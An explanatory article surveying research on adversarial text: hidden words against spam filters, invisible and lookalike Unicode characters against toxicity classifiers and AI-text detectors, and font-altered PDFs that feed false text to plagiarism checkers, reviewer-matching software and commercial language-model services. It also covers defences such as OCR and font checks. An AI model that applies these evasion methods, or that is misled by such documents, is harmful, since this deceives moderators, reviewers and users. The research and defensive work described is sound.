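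Dalmiere and colleagues also ran the emails through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. Neither kind of invisible text had a statistically significant link to the spam score, and the estimates leaned, if anything, towards a higher one. However, they used a newly installed copy and do not mention training its naive Bayes component, which good words are meant to mislead. The test is therefore better evidence about SpamAssassin's fixed rules than about that component.

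### Hidden text and language models as filters

Newer filters use language models, which take word order into account, but adding unrelated good words can still get spam past some of these models. Tang and Li (2025) tested this in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, using two older models, BERT and GPT-2, that they had trained to recognise spam. For the Enron emails, they chose 11 words by attacking a simpler filter and added them to spam at different points. Both models missed all of the spam when the words came first, but between 1.5% and 5.4% when the words came last, compared with 0.9% to 3.5% without an attack.

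The difference probably arises because Tang and Li's models read only the first 32 tokens of each message, a token being a word or a piece of one. This explanation is simpler than Tang and Li's, which is that language models use early context to interpret what follows. The 11 words were mostly unusual names, which split into several tokens each, so they could push nearly all of the real message out of view. Words at the end of a long message would have fallen outside the window and changed nothing. The 100% figure may therefore be due more to the short extract than to how language models work. Any filter that reads only the start of a message has this weakness, and hidden text makes it easier to exploit. Tang and Li note that nonsense at the top of an email would put off a human reader, but an invisible preheader avoids that problem.

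Talos tried a more recent model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, on the entire source code of a phishing email that imitated an Outlook notice about an expiring password. In one test, adding a little hidden text changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "positive". In the other, hidden text changed the answer from "Request Action", which matched what a recipient would see, to "Schedule Meeting". Talos calls the first a test of intent and the second a test of sentiment, apparently swapping the two names. It suggests that such changes could let an email evade a filter that uses these answers as evidence. Talos gives only these two examples, doesn't say how often the answers changed on repeated runs, and didn't ask the model whether the message was phishing.

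### Why hidden content alone doesn't identify spam

A filter could treat hidden content as a sign of spam, and Talos's comparison of spam with legitimate mail seems to support this. Talos searched messages that Cisco's customers had reclassified between 30 July and 1 September 2025 for nine simple style settings that can hide content, such as zero font size and full transparency. The settings appeared much more often in spam, which here included phishing and other threats, than in legitimate mail.

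The comparison measures how often messages contain a setting that can hide something, whether or not it hides text intended to mislead a filter. As Talos acknowledges, marketing emails hide tiny images that report when someone opens the message, and many legitimate emails contain one layout for phones and another for computers, and hide whichever doesn't fit the screen. The search also couldn't find zero-width characters or text in the background colour, and it looked for a font size of zero, which misses the one-pixel text used in the PayPal scam.

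The rates also may not hold for ordinary mail, because the sample consists of messages that customers reclassified when they disagreed with the filter's decision. The filter had probably got these messages wrong. Talos concludes that hiding irrelevant text occurs very frequently, "if not always", in spam rather than legitimate mail. A search for style settings can't show that, and the comparison doesn't give a false positive rate for a filter that blocked every message with such a setting.

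### Detecting hidden text, or removing it

Talos recommends both detecting hidden text and removing it before the message reaches the classifier. *Anticipating Hidden Text Salting in Emails* (2008) describes a method that classified emails as phishing using only the hiding tricks they contained. It reached an F-measure above 90%, a score that combines the share of flagged emails that were phishing with the share of phishing emails it caught. Legitimate mail probably hid less content then, before senders routinely designed separate layouts for phones, so the same method might flag more harmless messages today.

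A rule against hidden text must also add more to a message's spam score than the hidden words subtract. In SpamAssassin's *Bug 2282*, a user reported a spam message that the filter had passed as legitimate even though its rule against invisible fonts had fired. The report proposes either dropping hidden words or labelling them, so that the filter treats a hidden "kindergarten" as a different word from a visible one. With labelling, the filter would learn a separate weight for the hidden version, so the spammer would no longer benefit from the visible word's association with legitimate mail. If hidden copies of the word appeared mainly in spam, they would count against the message.

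Stripping hidden text works against all the uses that Talos observed. It restores the name Wells Fargo where hidden letters had broken it up, and it leaves only English where hidden French had been added. Zero-width characters need a separate step because they are invisible without any style setting. Stripping doesn't seem to cause many false alarms. In a test described in SpamAssassin's *Bug 2129*, a naive Bayes filter that received only visible text wrongly flagged 2 of 39,987 legitimate messages.

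But stripping hidden text discards evidence that a message is spam. In SpamAssassin's *Bug 3139*, a contributor objected in 2005 that the hidden padding had been a very good sign of spam, because most spammers chose words that the recipients didn't normally use. That matches Lowd and Meek's result for random dictionary words, but not for carefully chosen word lists. A filter can keep this evidence by recording what it removes and passing that on as a separate signal.

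The more serious risk is removing the wrong text. A participant in SpamAssassin's *Bug 3173* pointed out that a spammer might find a way to write visible text that the filter treats as invisible. The filter would then delete the offer and classify whatever was left. Emails with two layouts can cause the same error by accident, because the software has to work out which layout a given screen would show. Filters can avoid this problem by rendering the message and reading the image with OCR. In *VBSF* (Hossary and Tomasin, 2025), this raised the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter from 94% to 96%.

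A filter that strips hidden text would leave in place any good words that the recipient can see. Lowd and Meek note that a spammer can disguise a list of good words as ordinary prose, for instance by searching the web for paragraphs that happen to contain many of them. Such a paragraph could be visible below the offer, where few people would read it.

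## Invisible characters against toxicity classifiers

Phishers who put zero-width characters inside a bank's name exploit the fact that most software compares words by their stored characters, while people compare them by shape. The same weakness affects toxicity classifiers, which score comments for insults and threats so that websites can hold back abusive posts. Visible misspellings can be enough to get an insult past a classifier while keeping it readable. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington got words like "idiot" past Perspective, Google's new toxicity classifier, by misspelling them or adding punctuation. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues tested changes that readers can't see.

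### How identical text becomes different tokens

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number, and a font supplies a shape for each number. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers because they belong to different alphabets, but they look the same in most fonts. Other characters have no visible shape.

A classifier's tokenizer splits the extracted text into words or pieces of words and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. An invisible character in the middle of "soil" may make the tokenizer return "so", an unknown token and "il". A Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin one may make it return a rare token or mark the whole word as unknown. The model learned little about such tokens in training.

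In an example from Boucher and colleagues, an English-to-French model translated the sentence "And I think about my father." One invisible character split "about" into "a" and "bout", and the French output included "un bout", meaning "an end". The translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 100 to 19.3. With two invisible characters, one of which split "father" after "fat", the translation mentioned the speaker's body fat. With five, the score was 0.9 and the output was mostly the word "Et" repeated.

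### The four kinds of change

| Change | Why a reader misses it | What the tokenizer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | They have no shape or width | Broken words, with unknown tokens in between |
| Lookalike letters (homoglyphs) | Fonts draw both letters almost identically | Rare or unknown tokens |
| Reordering marks | Marks meant for right-to-left scripts make the display rearrange the stored letters | The letters in their stored, scrambled order |
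| Deletion marks | A stored backspace erases the letter before it on display | The erased letter along with the rest |

Deletion is the hardest to use in practice. Most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker has to submit the stored characters directly.

Boucher and colleagues tried all four attacks on eight systems for translation, toxicity detection, sentiment analysis, finding names in text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Three of the systems were commercial: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Perspective. The attacks were black-box. For each text, the team started with 32 random sets of changes, recombined them over up to ten rounds, and kept whichever set did the most damage. They allowed between zero and five changes per text. One change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three were enough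 to break most of them.

The toxicity experiment used 250 abusive sentences from a Wikipedia dataset and a classifier published by IBM. Lookalikes, reorderings and deletions cut the classifier's performance by up to 75%. In one example, five deleted letters lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. Perspective's performance also fell as the number of changes increased, although that test covered only 50 sentences.

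Zero-width characters had no effect on IBM's classifier. Boucher and colleagues suspect that its tokenizer ignores them, which is consistent with IBM having built the classifier on BERT, a language model whose standard tokenizer deletes such characters. That tokenizer also deletes backspaces and direction marks, but this doesn't undo the attacks that use them. The letter a backspace would have erased is still in the text, and the letters that direction marks would have rearranged are still in scrambled order.

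### Hiding pages from search engines

*Bad Characters* also suggested that a dishonest company could hide bad news in its financial filings from the search engines analysts use. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of hiding works in *Boosting Big Brother*. They copied articles from Simple English Wikipedia to their own site, altered the titles and text throughout with one method at a time, and got Google and Bing to index the copies. They searched those copies for each article's ordinary title. The table shows how often the right page was missing from the first page of results, compared with unaltered copies.

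| Change | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 98% | 99% |
| Lookalike letters | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Reordering marks | 100% | 77% | 99% |
| Backspace | 100% | 58% | 99% |

Google evidently discards the joiner and the non-joiner but not the zero-width space. The Google and Bing figures come from 100 articles, some of which the engines had not indexed. The test of Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, used the whole encyclopedia. The team notified the companies behind the commercial engines before publishing, so those engines may have changed since.

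Smaller changes in the query can also affect search results. When an ordinary question contained three reordering marks, Google returned only about a tenth of its usual results. An attacker can use this to promote pages by posting a drug's name with altered characters on social media. Someone who copies the name into a search engine may get mainly the attacker's pages, which spell it the same way.

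The team also submitted 50 plagiarised quotations to Grammarly's plagiarism checker. When the text was altered as heavily as possible, the checker missed all 50 under every method of alteration the team could test. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) describes two methods that researchers have proposed for catching plagiarism disguised with lookalike characters. One replaces each lookalike with the character it resembles, using a list that Unicode publishes. The other scores similarity by the share of character positions at which two texts differ, so a few swapped letters barely change the score.

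### Why the attack removes evidence and rarely adds any

Suppose a toxicity classifier adds up evidence like a naive Bayes filter. Two insults in a comment count +3 each and the other words −1 combined, so the comment scores +5. If the poster alters both insults into unknown tokens with weights near zero, the score falls to about −1 and the comment passes. Altering more words wouldn't lower it much further, because an unknown token is poor evidence for anything. For the same reason, altered characters can't make the gardening page look like a page about solar energy, which would take intact words that the software already associates with solar energy.

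A few changes can be enough because a few words contain much of the evidence. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same attack to hide evidence from a fact-checking system. The search for effective changes often selected names and main verbs, which connect the evidence to the claim.

There are exceptions. Deletion marks can plant content, because a whole word followed by enough backspaces works as ordinary hidden text. An attacker who can query the system repeatedly can also steer it towards a chosen label. With five changes, Boucher and colleagues got the sentence-comparison model to return the label they wanted up to 80% of the time, against about 33% with no changes. They did almost as well, at 79.6%, when they could see only the label, not the probabilities.

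Detectors of AI-written text are a clearer exception. Many of them measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human documents, then inserted zero-width characters into both human and machine text. A detector based on average word probability then flagged 98% of the human documents, and one called Binoculars flagged 62%. This is probably because a language model soon starts predicting another invisible character after each letter, which makes the whole text look predictable. Someone could therefore get another person's essay flagged by adding invisible characters to it.

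Two other detectors, both trained classifiers, changed in the opposite direction. They had caught about a quarter of the machine-written documents and caught none after the alteration. A more accurate detector isn't necessarily safer. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human documents with a small language model, and 99.9% with a larger one that was better on clean text.

### Newer classifiers and language models

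The attack still works on small classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) swapped lookalike letters into AI-written texts that a detector built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, had caught every time. With 5% of the characters changed, about 15 per text, 13% of the texts escaped detection. With 20% changed, 41% escaped, and changing more characters didn't raise that share.

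*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible and lookalike characters sent in real text messages arrived intact and looked identical on Android phones and iPhones.

Large language models cope better. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that many still did well on school maths problems that contained several times as many invisible characters as visible ones, partly because they wrote out a clean version of the problem while reasoning. Moderation may not work the same way, since a model that has to label a comment immediately can't do this. In the 2023 search tests, reordering marks changed all the sources that Bing's chatbot cited, and lookalikes changed 93% of them.

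In *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025), altered characters still got hate speech past Perspective. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Sites that rely on it should test a replacement against all four kinds of change, because vulnerability depends so much on the tokenizer.

### Cleaning the text, and what cleaning breaks

Each kind of change needs its own repair. Software can delete invisible characters and replace lookalikes using a table that maps each one to the common letter. For reordering marks, it has to work out the order in which the letters appear on screen and store them in that order. For deletion marks, it has to carry out the deletions.

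Unicode normalisation does only part of this. *Data interference* (2025) describes the two kinds of equivalence behind it. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser, and normalising by it loses information, for example by turning 10² into 102. Neither kind changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters.

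Shill and Nandi combined compatibility normalisation with the deletion of zero-width characters and a table of 47 lookalike characters. For text altered with zero-width characters, this restored 97% of documents exactly, and the detector that had flagged 98% of human documents went back to flagging 1%. For text altered with lookalikes, detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level, depending on the detector.

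A longer table, Unicode's full list of lookalikes, did worse overall. It has 1,861 entries for basic Latin characters and caught 98% of the substituted letters, against 62% for the short table, but it also rewrote 15% of unaltered documents, against 3%. It raised the false positive rate of four of the nine detectors on clean human text, while the short table raised none. This is partly because the full list merges characters that English distinguishes, such as capital "I" and lowercase "l".

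These tests used only English. In Russian, a lookalike table would damage ordinary words, turning "сор" (litter) into the English "cop". A filter could apply the table only to words that mix alphabets, but it would then miss an English word spelled entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

Deleting invisible characters causes similar trouble because ordinary text uses them too. Persian uses the non-joiner inside many words to keep adjacent letters from connecting, and several South Asian scripts use the joiner and non-joiner to control how consonants combine. Khmer and Thai don't put spaces between words, so writers sometimes mark the boundaries with zero-width spaces. Arabic and Hebrew text may need direction marks where it includes English or numbers, and many emoji consist of several characters linked by joiners.

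A site can clean only the copy it sends to the classifier, which leaves the text people read intact. The classifier would still get worse input in languages such as Persian, so the rules should depend on the script. A non-joiner is almost never needed between two Latin letters but usually is between two Persian letters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) likewise recommends filtering specific patterns of characters instead of whole Unicode categories, partly to preserve emoji. But a filter that covers too few characters would miss some of the 130 invisible characters in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*.

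The alternative is to render the text as an image and read it with OCR, which needs no list. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues tested this on the translation model, using 500 altered sentences for each kind of change. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalikes. It also lowered the BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misreads ordinary text. The researchers had tuned the OCR program to the one font they used for rendering, and the sentences were in English, so the drop could be larger for scripts that OCR handles less well.

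## PDFs that show one text and give software another

Lookalike letters work because the stored character isn't the one a reader takes it for. A font in a PDF can cause the same kind of mismatch. The file stores ordinary words in ordinary letters, but the page shows different words, and no text is hidden.

### How a font separates the two texts

A PDF page stores numeric codes, and a font embedded in the file supplies the shape to draw for each code. Liu and Ming explain that software extracting the text first looks for a table in the font that translates each code into a Unicode character. If there is no table, it infers the character from the name of the shape, and if that fails, it treats the code itself as the character. The table doesn't affect what the viewer draws, and the extraction software doesn't check the shapes, so the extracted text can differ from the text on the page.

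An attacker can alter either the table or the shapes inside the font. Liu and Ming changed the table. In their example, a code still draws "R", but extraction returns "A" wherever that code appears. An attacker can instead rearrange the shapes. Suppose the owner of the gardening page publishes it as a PDF and stores the word "solar" wherever readers should see "soil". The font draws "s" and "o" normally, draws "l" as "i" and "a" as "l", and draws nothing for "r". The owner uses this font only for that word, so the rest of the page looks normal.

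The altered font changes word counts more efficiently than hidden text does. Outranking "soil" took at least 13 hidden copies of "solar". The altered font cuts the count for "soil" from 12 to 0 and raises the count for "solar" to 12, without making the page longer or more repetitive. The compression test that search companies used against keyword stuffing would therefore not flag the page.

Liu and Ming tested ten programs for both display and extraction, and six systems for extraction only. The changed table misled most of the ten and all of the six. Fonts without a table gave less predictable results. When a test page showed the letters ABC using shapes with misleading names, MuPDF returned "CAB", PDFMiner returned the correct "ABC", and OpenDataLoader returned nothing.

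The PDF format also lets an author attach replacement text to a passage, a feature meant for accessibility and copying. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows "SAFE" and the replacement text is "FRAUD". This misled five of the ten programs but none of the six extraction systems, probably because those six ignore the feature.

### Steering a paper to a chosen reviewer

Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *PDF Mirage*, used altered fonts to attack three kinds of service that extract text from PDFs. One was the software that large academic conferences use to match submitted papers with reviewers. It compares the frequent words in a submission with those in each reviewer's publications. An author colluding with a reviewer wants the software to send the paper to that reviewer.

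The attacker first lists the keywords, or uncommon words used often, in the paper and in the reviewer's publications, each from most to least frequent. The attacker then pairs words from the two lists and builds fonts that display the paper's word where the file stores the reviewer's. Each replacement removes evidence of the paper's real subject and adds evidence of the reviewer's field.

Two problems complicate this. Paired words often differ in length, as "soil" and "solar" do. And a font can draw only one shape for each character code. To show "garden" where the file stores "energy", the attacker needs a second font, because the first "e" has to look like "g" and the second like "r". The number of fonts therefore grows with the number of words replaced.

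Markwood and colleagues tested the attack on their own reproduction of the system used by INFOCOM, a computer networking conference. The system used latent semantic indexing, which compresses word counts so that words that tend to occur together count as related. They trained it on 2,094 recent papers by the 114 members of a security conference's programme committee and used 100 other papers as submissions. For each submission, they measured how many words and fonts it took to match the paper to one chosen reviewer. They also steered a paper towards three reviewers at once.

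The experiment shows that the matching software can be misled, but a real conference might not have assigned the reviewer, because programme chairs can change assignments. The attacker also has to guess which of the reviewer's papers the conference uses, though publications are usually public. Later studies attacked reviewer matching without altering fonts, including by changing a paper's visible wording.

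### Lowering a plagiarism score

A plagiarism checker looks for text that a submission shares with other documents. Someone who copies a paper can store gibberish in the PDF and use a font that displays it as the copied text. The checker then finds no matches, which is suspicious because honest papers share common phrases with other work. Markwood and colleagues therefore aimed for a low similarity score that would look natural.

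They tried three ways of choosing what to scramble. The first scrambled every letter, then restored letters in order of their frequency in the language until the score reached the target. The second scrambled every word, then restored distinct words by frequency. The third scrambled words at random with a set probability, which they adjusted to reach the target.

Scrambling fewer than half the words in a copied document can hide most of the matches from a checker. Suppose the checker counts only sequences of five matching words, and 37% of the words in a fully copied text are scrambled at random. The chance that five words in a row are all intact is 0.63 to the fifth power, so only about 10% of the five-word sequences would still match.

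Markwood and colleagues applied the fonts to ten published papers and aimed for scores between 5% and 15% in Turnitin, a checker that many universities use. They report that the attack made Turnitin ineffective. The test covered only ten papers and took place in or before 2017, so it doesn't show how well the current software would do. Unlike the reviewer attack, this one stores words that aren't real, so a simple spelling check of the extracted text could expose it. A marker could also expose it by pasting a paragraph from the PDF into another program.

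### What plagiarism checkers say they flag

Turnitin now flags some text manipulations for a person to review. Turnitin's *Integrity Flags in the new, enhanced Similarity Report* describes flags for hidden text and replaced characters, and mentions "further text manipulations" without explaining them. The software checks documents of at least 500 characters, not counting spaces, or about a hundred words. Turnitin's *Integrity flags in the new Similarity Report* describes the same flags for iThenticate, the company's checker for publishers and researchers.

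Turnitin's main example of hidden text is white text on a white page, which a student can use to inflate the word count or break up copied passages. A student may also be able to keep a copied passage out of the similarity report by putting invisible quotation marks around it, because markers can set Turnitin to exclude quotations. The University of Queensland tells staff to switch that setting off and look at the matches again.

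Replaced characters are lookalike letters from other alphabets. Turnitin swaps them back before it searches for matches, so they shouldn't lower the score, but it still flags them because they suggest an intention to cheat. The University of Queensland describes a related trick that replaces the spaces between words with hidden characters. Turnitin usually changes these back too. When it doesn't, staff can replace the characters themselves and resubmit the file.

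An altered font fits neither description, because the text is visible and the stored characters can all come from one alphabet. Turnitin may check fonts as one of its "further text manipulations", but its documentation doesn't mention fonts.

Turnitin cautions that a flag doesn't necessarily mean there is a problem. When Oxford Brookes University tested the software, it flagged visible text as hidden, according to the university's *What are Turnitin flags in Feedback Studio*. The University of Reading's *Turnitin* guide notes that unconventional formatting or a student's own fonts can also cause flags. A marker should therefore look at the passage before accusing anyone.

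### Planting false content in search indexes

For the third attack, Markwood and colleagues disguised entire documents. A spammer could use this to make a PDF appear in searches for one subject but show an advert for something else when opened. Replacing every word would take too many specially built fonts, so they made one font for each visible character, about 84 in total. The "g" font draws a "g" whatever character code the file stores. By choosing a font for each position, the attacker can make any stored text display as any other text. Because spaces can be disguised too, the stored and displayed words no longer have to match in length.

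Researchers disguised five well-known papers as gibberish and submitted them to four search engines. The attack worked on Bing and DuckDuckGo, which indexed the papers and kept them in the index. Yahoo's spam detection caught the papers at first but later let them through. Google also indexed the papers, but the attack failed there and Google later removed them. On each engine, the result was the same for all five papers.

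Google's resistance may not have lasted. A later study of the same kind of attack, *Content Subversion Against Information-Based Systems* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025), lists Google among the search engines whose indexes the attack reached. Neither result shows that a disguised PDF would rank highly for a popular search, where it would compete with many genuine pages.

### Altered fonts and AI platforms

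In *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs, arXiv, and More*, Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested six AI platforms on PDFs that looked the same as harmless ones but had rearranged fonts. Most of the platforms that extracted text got the wrong words. Those that used OCR were robust because they read the shapes on the page, as a person does.

Luo and colleagues also looked at how the preprint server arXiv recognises PDFs made with TeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and computer science. They found that arXiv relies on the file's metadata and on clues from its fonts, and they bypassed the check completely without changing how the pages looked.

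An altered font may be harder for a language model to detect than hidden text. If a Word file contains a visible statement and a hidden one that contradicts it, the model receives both and can point out the conflict. With an altered font, the model receives only the false wording, so it can notice a conflict only if the rest of the document contradicts that wording.

In March 2026, Liu and Ming sent one-page PDFs to seven commercial services through their programming interfaces and asked for a summary or the answer to a question. The PDFs used 25 tricks, including altered fonts, replacement text, hidden text and scrambled reading order. Twelve of the tricks worked on Gemini 3 and 21 on GPT-5.4, with the other five services in between. A trick counted if it worked at least once in ten attempts, a generous rule, but about 95% of the successful combinations of trick, service and task worked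 at least eight times. The same documents without the tricks never produced the false answer in 1,260 runs.

Some services block certain kinds of hidden text but still accept text from an altered font. A filter that looks for invisible text doesn't catch this because all the text is visible. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 no longer returned text placed off the page, shrunk almost to nothing or flattened to zero height, all of which had worked on GPT-5.4. Changed translation tables and replacement text still worked. Only 7 of 11 hidden-text tricks worked on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but every trick that used a changed table or replacement text did.

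The model seems to matter less than the software that extracts the file's text. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in ability, but the same 15 tricks worked on all three. A buyer can't assume a more capable model will be safer, and updating the extraction software could change the result even if the model stays the same.

### Checking the font instead of the page

The obvious defence is to run OCR on every page and compare the result with the extracted text. Markwood and colleagues objected that this takes a lot of computing and causes many false alarms. Liu and Ming needed more than 20 seconds on average to render an academic paper and read it with OCR.

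Markwood and colleagues proposed checking the fonts instead. Their program finds the character codes the document uses in each font, draws each code once in that font, and runs OCR on the drawing. If the OCR result differs from the stored character, the program reports an attack. Liu, Lu and colleagues patented this procedure in *Content masking attacks against information-based services and defenses thereto* (2023).

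Checking each character once per font, instead of every time it appears, reduces the work. Markwood and colleagues estimate that it leaves 100 to 2,000 characters to check instead of the 50,000 to 75,000 in a whole document, at least 25 times fewer. Checking only the characters the document uses also helps, because a font can contain up to 65,536.

Some special characters cause false alarms. For example, OCR may read the Icelandic letter "þ" as "p", and the program would then report a mismatch in a harmless file. The program therefore keeps a list of lookalike characters and treats each one as the common letter it resembles. As a result, the check probably wouldn't report lookalike letters as an attack, so such letters still need the repairs that toxicity filters use.

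Markwood and colleagues compared the font check with OCR of the whole document in three tests. The first used ten PDFs with 5% to 20% of the characters disguised, and the second used ten PDFs of one to ten pages with 30% disguised. The third timed both methods on twenty PDFs of up to twenty pages. They concluded that the font check was more accurate and faster. All forty files contained disguised text, though, so the tests are better evidence of how well the check catches the attack than of how often it would flag an honest document.

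Mismatched fonts also appear in PDFs that are not attacks. *Obfuscated PDF* describes deliberately rearranging a font to discourage people from copying text, which amounts to encrypting the text with a simple substitution cipher. Other mismatches are accidents. In the DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the testers planned to use the embedded text of an ordinary PDF as the correct version but found systematic errors in it. Liu and Ming found missing or incomplete font information in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, mostly because of how TeX embeds fonts. They inspected 30 of these cases, and all were harmless.

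The font check also can't detect attacks that leave every character correctly matched to its shape. In *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025), the attackers stored the letters of an AI-written text in scrambled order and placed each one at its proper position on the page. Readers saw normal text, but software extracted the letters in the scrambled order, and a detector of AI writing classified the text as human-written.

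## Topic models that assign papers to reviewers

Large computer science conferences receive thousands of papers at a single deadline, and the organisers usually have only a couple of days to find reviewers. Many therefore rely on matching software of the kind that Markwood and colleagues misled with altered fonts in 2017. Some systems compare topics instead of words, and these are harder to mislead because a topic model uses nearly every word in the paper.

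### How a topic model scores a reviewer

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, describe a document as if its author chose each word in two random steps, first picking a topic according to the document's topic shares and then picking a word according to that topic's word probabilities. People don't write this way, but the assumption lets software infer topics from the words. The software learns the topics from a large collection of documents, then estimates the topic shares of each new document.

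One common method of estimating the shares, Gibbs sampling, starts by assigning each word in the document to a topic. It then goes through the document hundreds of times and reassigns one word at a time. The chance that a word goes to a particular topic is proportional to

(the word's probability in the topic) × (the number of the document's other words in the topic + α)

where α is a small constant that keeps every topic possible. A word like "plant", which could belong to gardening or to power generation, therefore tends to join the topic that already has more of the document's words. At the end, the software computes

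share of topic k = (words in topic k + α) / (all words + K × α)

where K is the number of topics.

Suppose a model has 120 topics and an α of 0.1, and assigns the gardening page's 1,000 visible words to gardening and its 100 hidden words to energy. The energy topic's share is 100.1 / 1,112, or about 9%, and gardening's is about 90%. The owner would have to hide 1,000 words, or 500 copies of "solar energy", to make the shares equal. The earlier figure of 250 copies applies if a stop list first removes half of the visible words.

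The software joins each reviewer's publications into one document and estimates that document's topic shares too. To score a reviewer for a paper, it multiplies the paper's share of each topic by the reviewer's share and adds up the results. It then looks for the assignment with the highest total score, within limits on the number of papers per reviewer and reviewers per paper.

The table treats the gardening page as a submitted paper and gives the scores of four imaginary reviewers, ignoring α.

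| Reviewer's publications | Unaltered paper | 100 hidden words | 1,000 hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% gardening, 10% energy | 0.900 | 0.827 | 0.500 |
| 80% gardening, 20% cookery | 0.800 | 0.727 | 0.400 |
| 78% gardening, 22% energy | 0.780 | 0.729 | 0.500 |
| 20% gardening, 80% energy | 0.200 | 0.255 | 0.500 |

If the paper gets two reviewers, 100 hidden words are enough to replace the reviewer who writes about cookery with the gardener who also writes about energy, even though the paper is still 90% about gardening. Getting the energy specialist assigned takes more than 1,000 hidden words. An attacker therefore needs far fewer words to get a reviewer from a neighbouring field than to change the paper's main topic.

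### Replacing words with similar ones

*EvaLDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of attacks that alter a document after the LDA model has finished training. The attacker knows the model completely and may replace a small fraction of a document's words, each with a similar word, to raise the share of one chosen topic.

They argue that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Finding the best substitute for a single word is easy, because the attacker can try the whole vocabulary. Choosing which words to replace is hard, because the value of one replacement can depend on the others, and there are more than 10^76 ways to choose 32 words from a paper of 3,211. The proof equates this choice with the known NP-hard problem of picking a limited number of items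 to minimise some function of those items. It doesn't show that the gain in an LDA model can take the form of any such function, which a complete proof would need.

Even if the result holds, it offers little protection, because an attacker needs only a good set of replacements, not the best one. Zhou and colleagues estimate the effect of each replacement separately, using a formula that avoids the slow sampling, then make those with the largest effects.

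Their main test used 50 papers from NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Replacing 1% of the words, or about 32 in a paper of average length, moved the chosen topic from tenth place to about seventh and raised its share by only 1.7 percentage points. When the attack could use only dictionary synonyms, the topic moved up by about half a place. Most of the effect depended on looser substitutes, which can change what a sentence means.

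The attack worked much better on one short text, a 111-word news story about a murder trial. Zhou and colleagues replaced "testimony" with "conviction" and "judge" with "prosecutor", which moved the chosen topic from tenth place to fourth and raised its share from 2% to 13%. The two words make up less than 2% of the story, so most of the gain must have come from other words that the model reassigned to the topic. "Charges" and "trial" became prominent in it after the change. But the altered story reports a conviction where the original reported testimony, and a careful reader might well notice.

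### An attack on a simulated conference

In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) attacked Autobid, an open-source program that helped assign reviewers in 2017 and 2018 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Autobid extracts the text of each PDF with pdftotext, reduces the words to their stems, deletes stop words, and scores reviewers with LDA as described above.

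Eisenhofer and colleagues simulated the 2022 conference with its real committee of 165 reviewers, using 20 publications to represent each one. They did not have the original submissions, so they used 32 accepted papers whose source files were public. Each paper went to the five reviewers with the highest scores. The attacker tried to select a reviewer ranked sixth to tenth, to reject one ranked in the top five, or to do both. The researchers did not target reviewers ranked below tenth because a very unsuitable assignment would look suspicious.

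The attack alternates between working on the paper's word counts and its source files. When working on the counts, it looks for words typical of the wanted reviewer but not of rival reviewers with similar scores, because words typical of both would raise the rivals' scores too. It adds a batch of the words it finds to the counts, or removes words typical of the rivals, then checks the new ranking and keeps several promising versions to build on.

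The attack then edits the source files to produce the new word counts. The edits rarely match them exactly, because a sentence written to include one word adds others. The attack extracts the text of the edited paper and resumes the search from the counts it finds. With a single round, 77% of attempts succeeded, even though the attacker could change the file format freely. Repeating the rounds raised this to 100%.

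The attack can make the following changes.

| Change | Type | Adds words | Removes words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra entries in the bibliography | Wording | Yes | No |
| Synonyms | Wording | Yes | Yes |
| Spelling mistakes | Wording | No | Yes |
| Sentences written by a language model | Wording | Yes | No |
| Lookalike letters | Encoding | No | Yes |
| Replacement text attached to visible words | File format | Yes | Yes |

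Readers can see the changes in wording, but an author can pass them off as honest mistakes or ordinary citations. The other two are nearly invisible on the page but hard to explain away if someone finds them.

With full access to the system and no limit on hidden changes, 99.7% of the attacks succeeded, and the median run took about seven minutes. In the next table, the numbers of changed words are medians.

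| Goal | Words changed | Largest change to the count of one word |
|---|---|---|
| Select a reviewer | 704 | 17 |
| Reject a reviewer | 1,032 | 43 |
| Replace one reviewer with another | 2,059 | 62 |

Selecting a reviewer meant changing about 9% of the average 7,649-word paper, and rejecting one meant changing about 13%. Rejecting is harder because a high-scoring reviewer shares many topics with the others near the top. A check for keyword stuffing might miss these attacks because they spread the changes over dozens of words.

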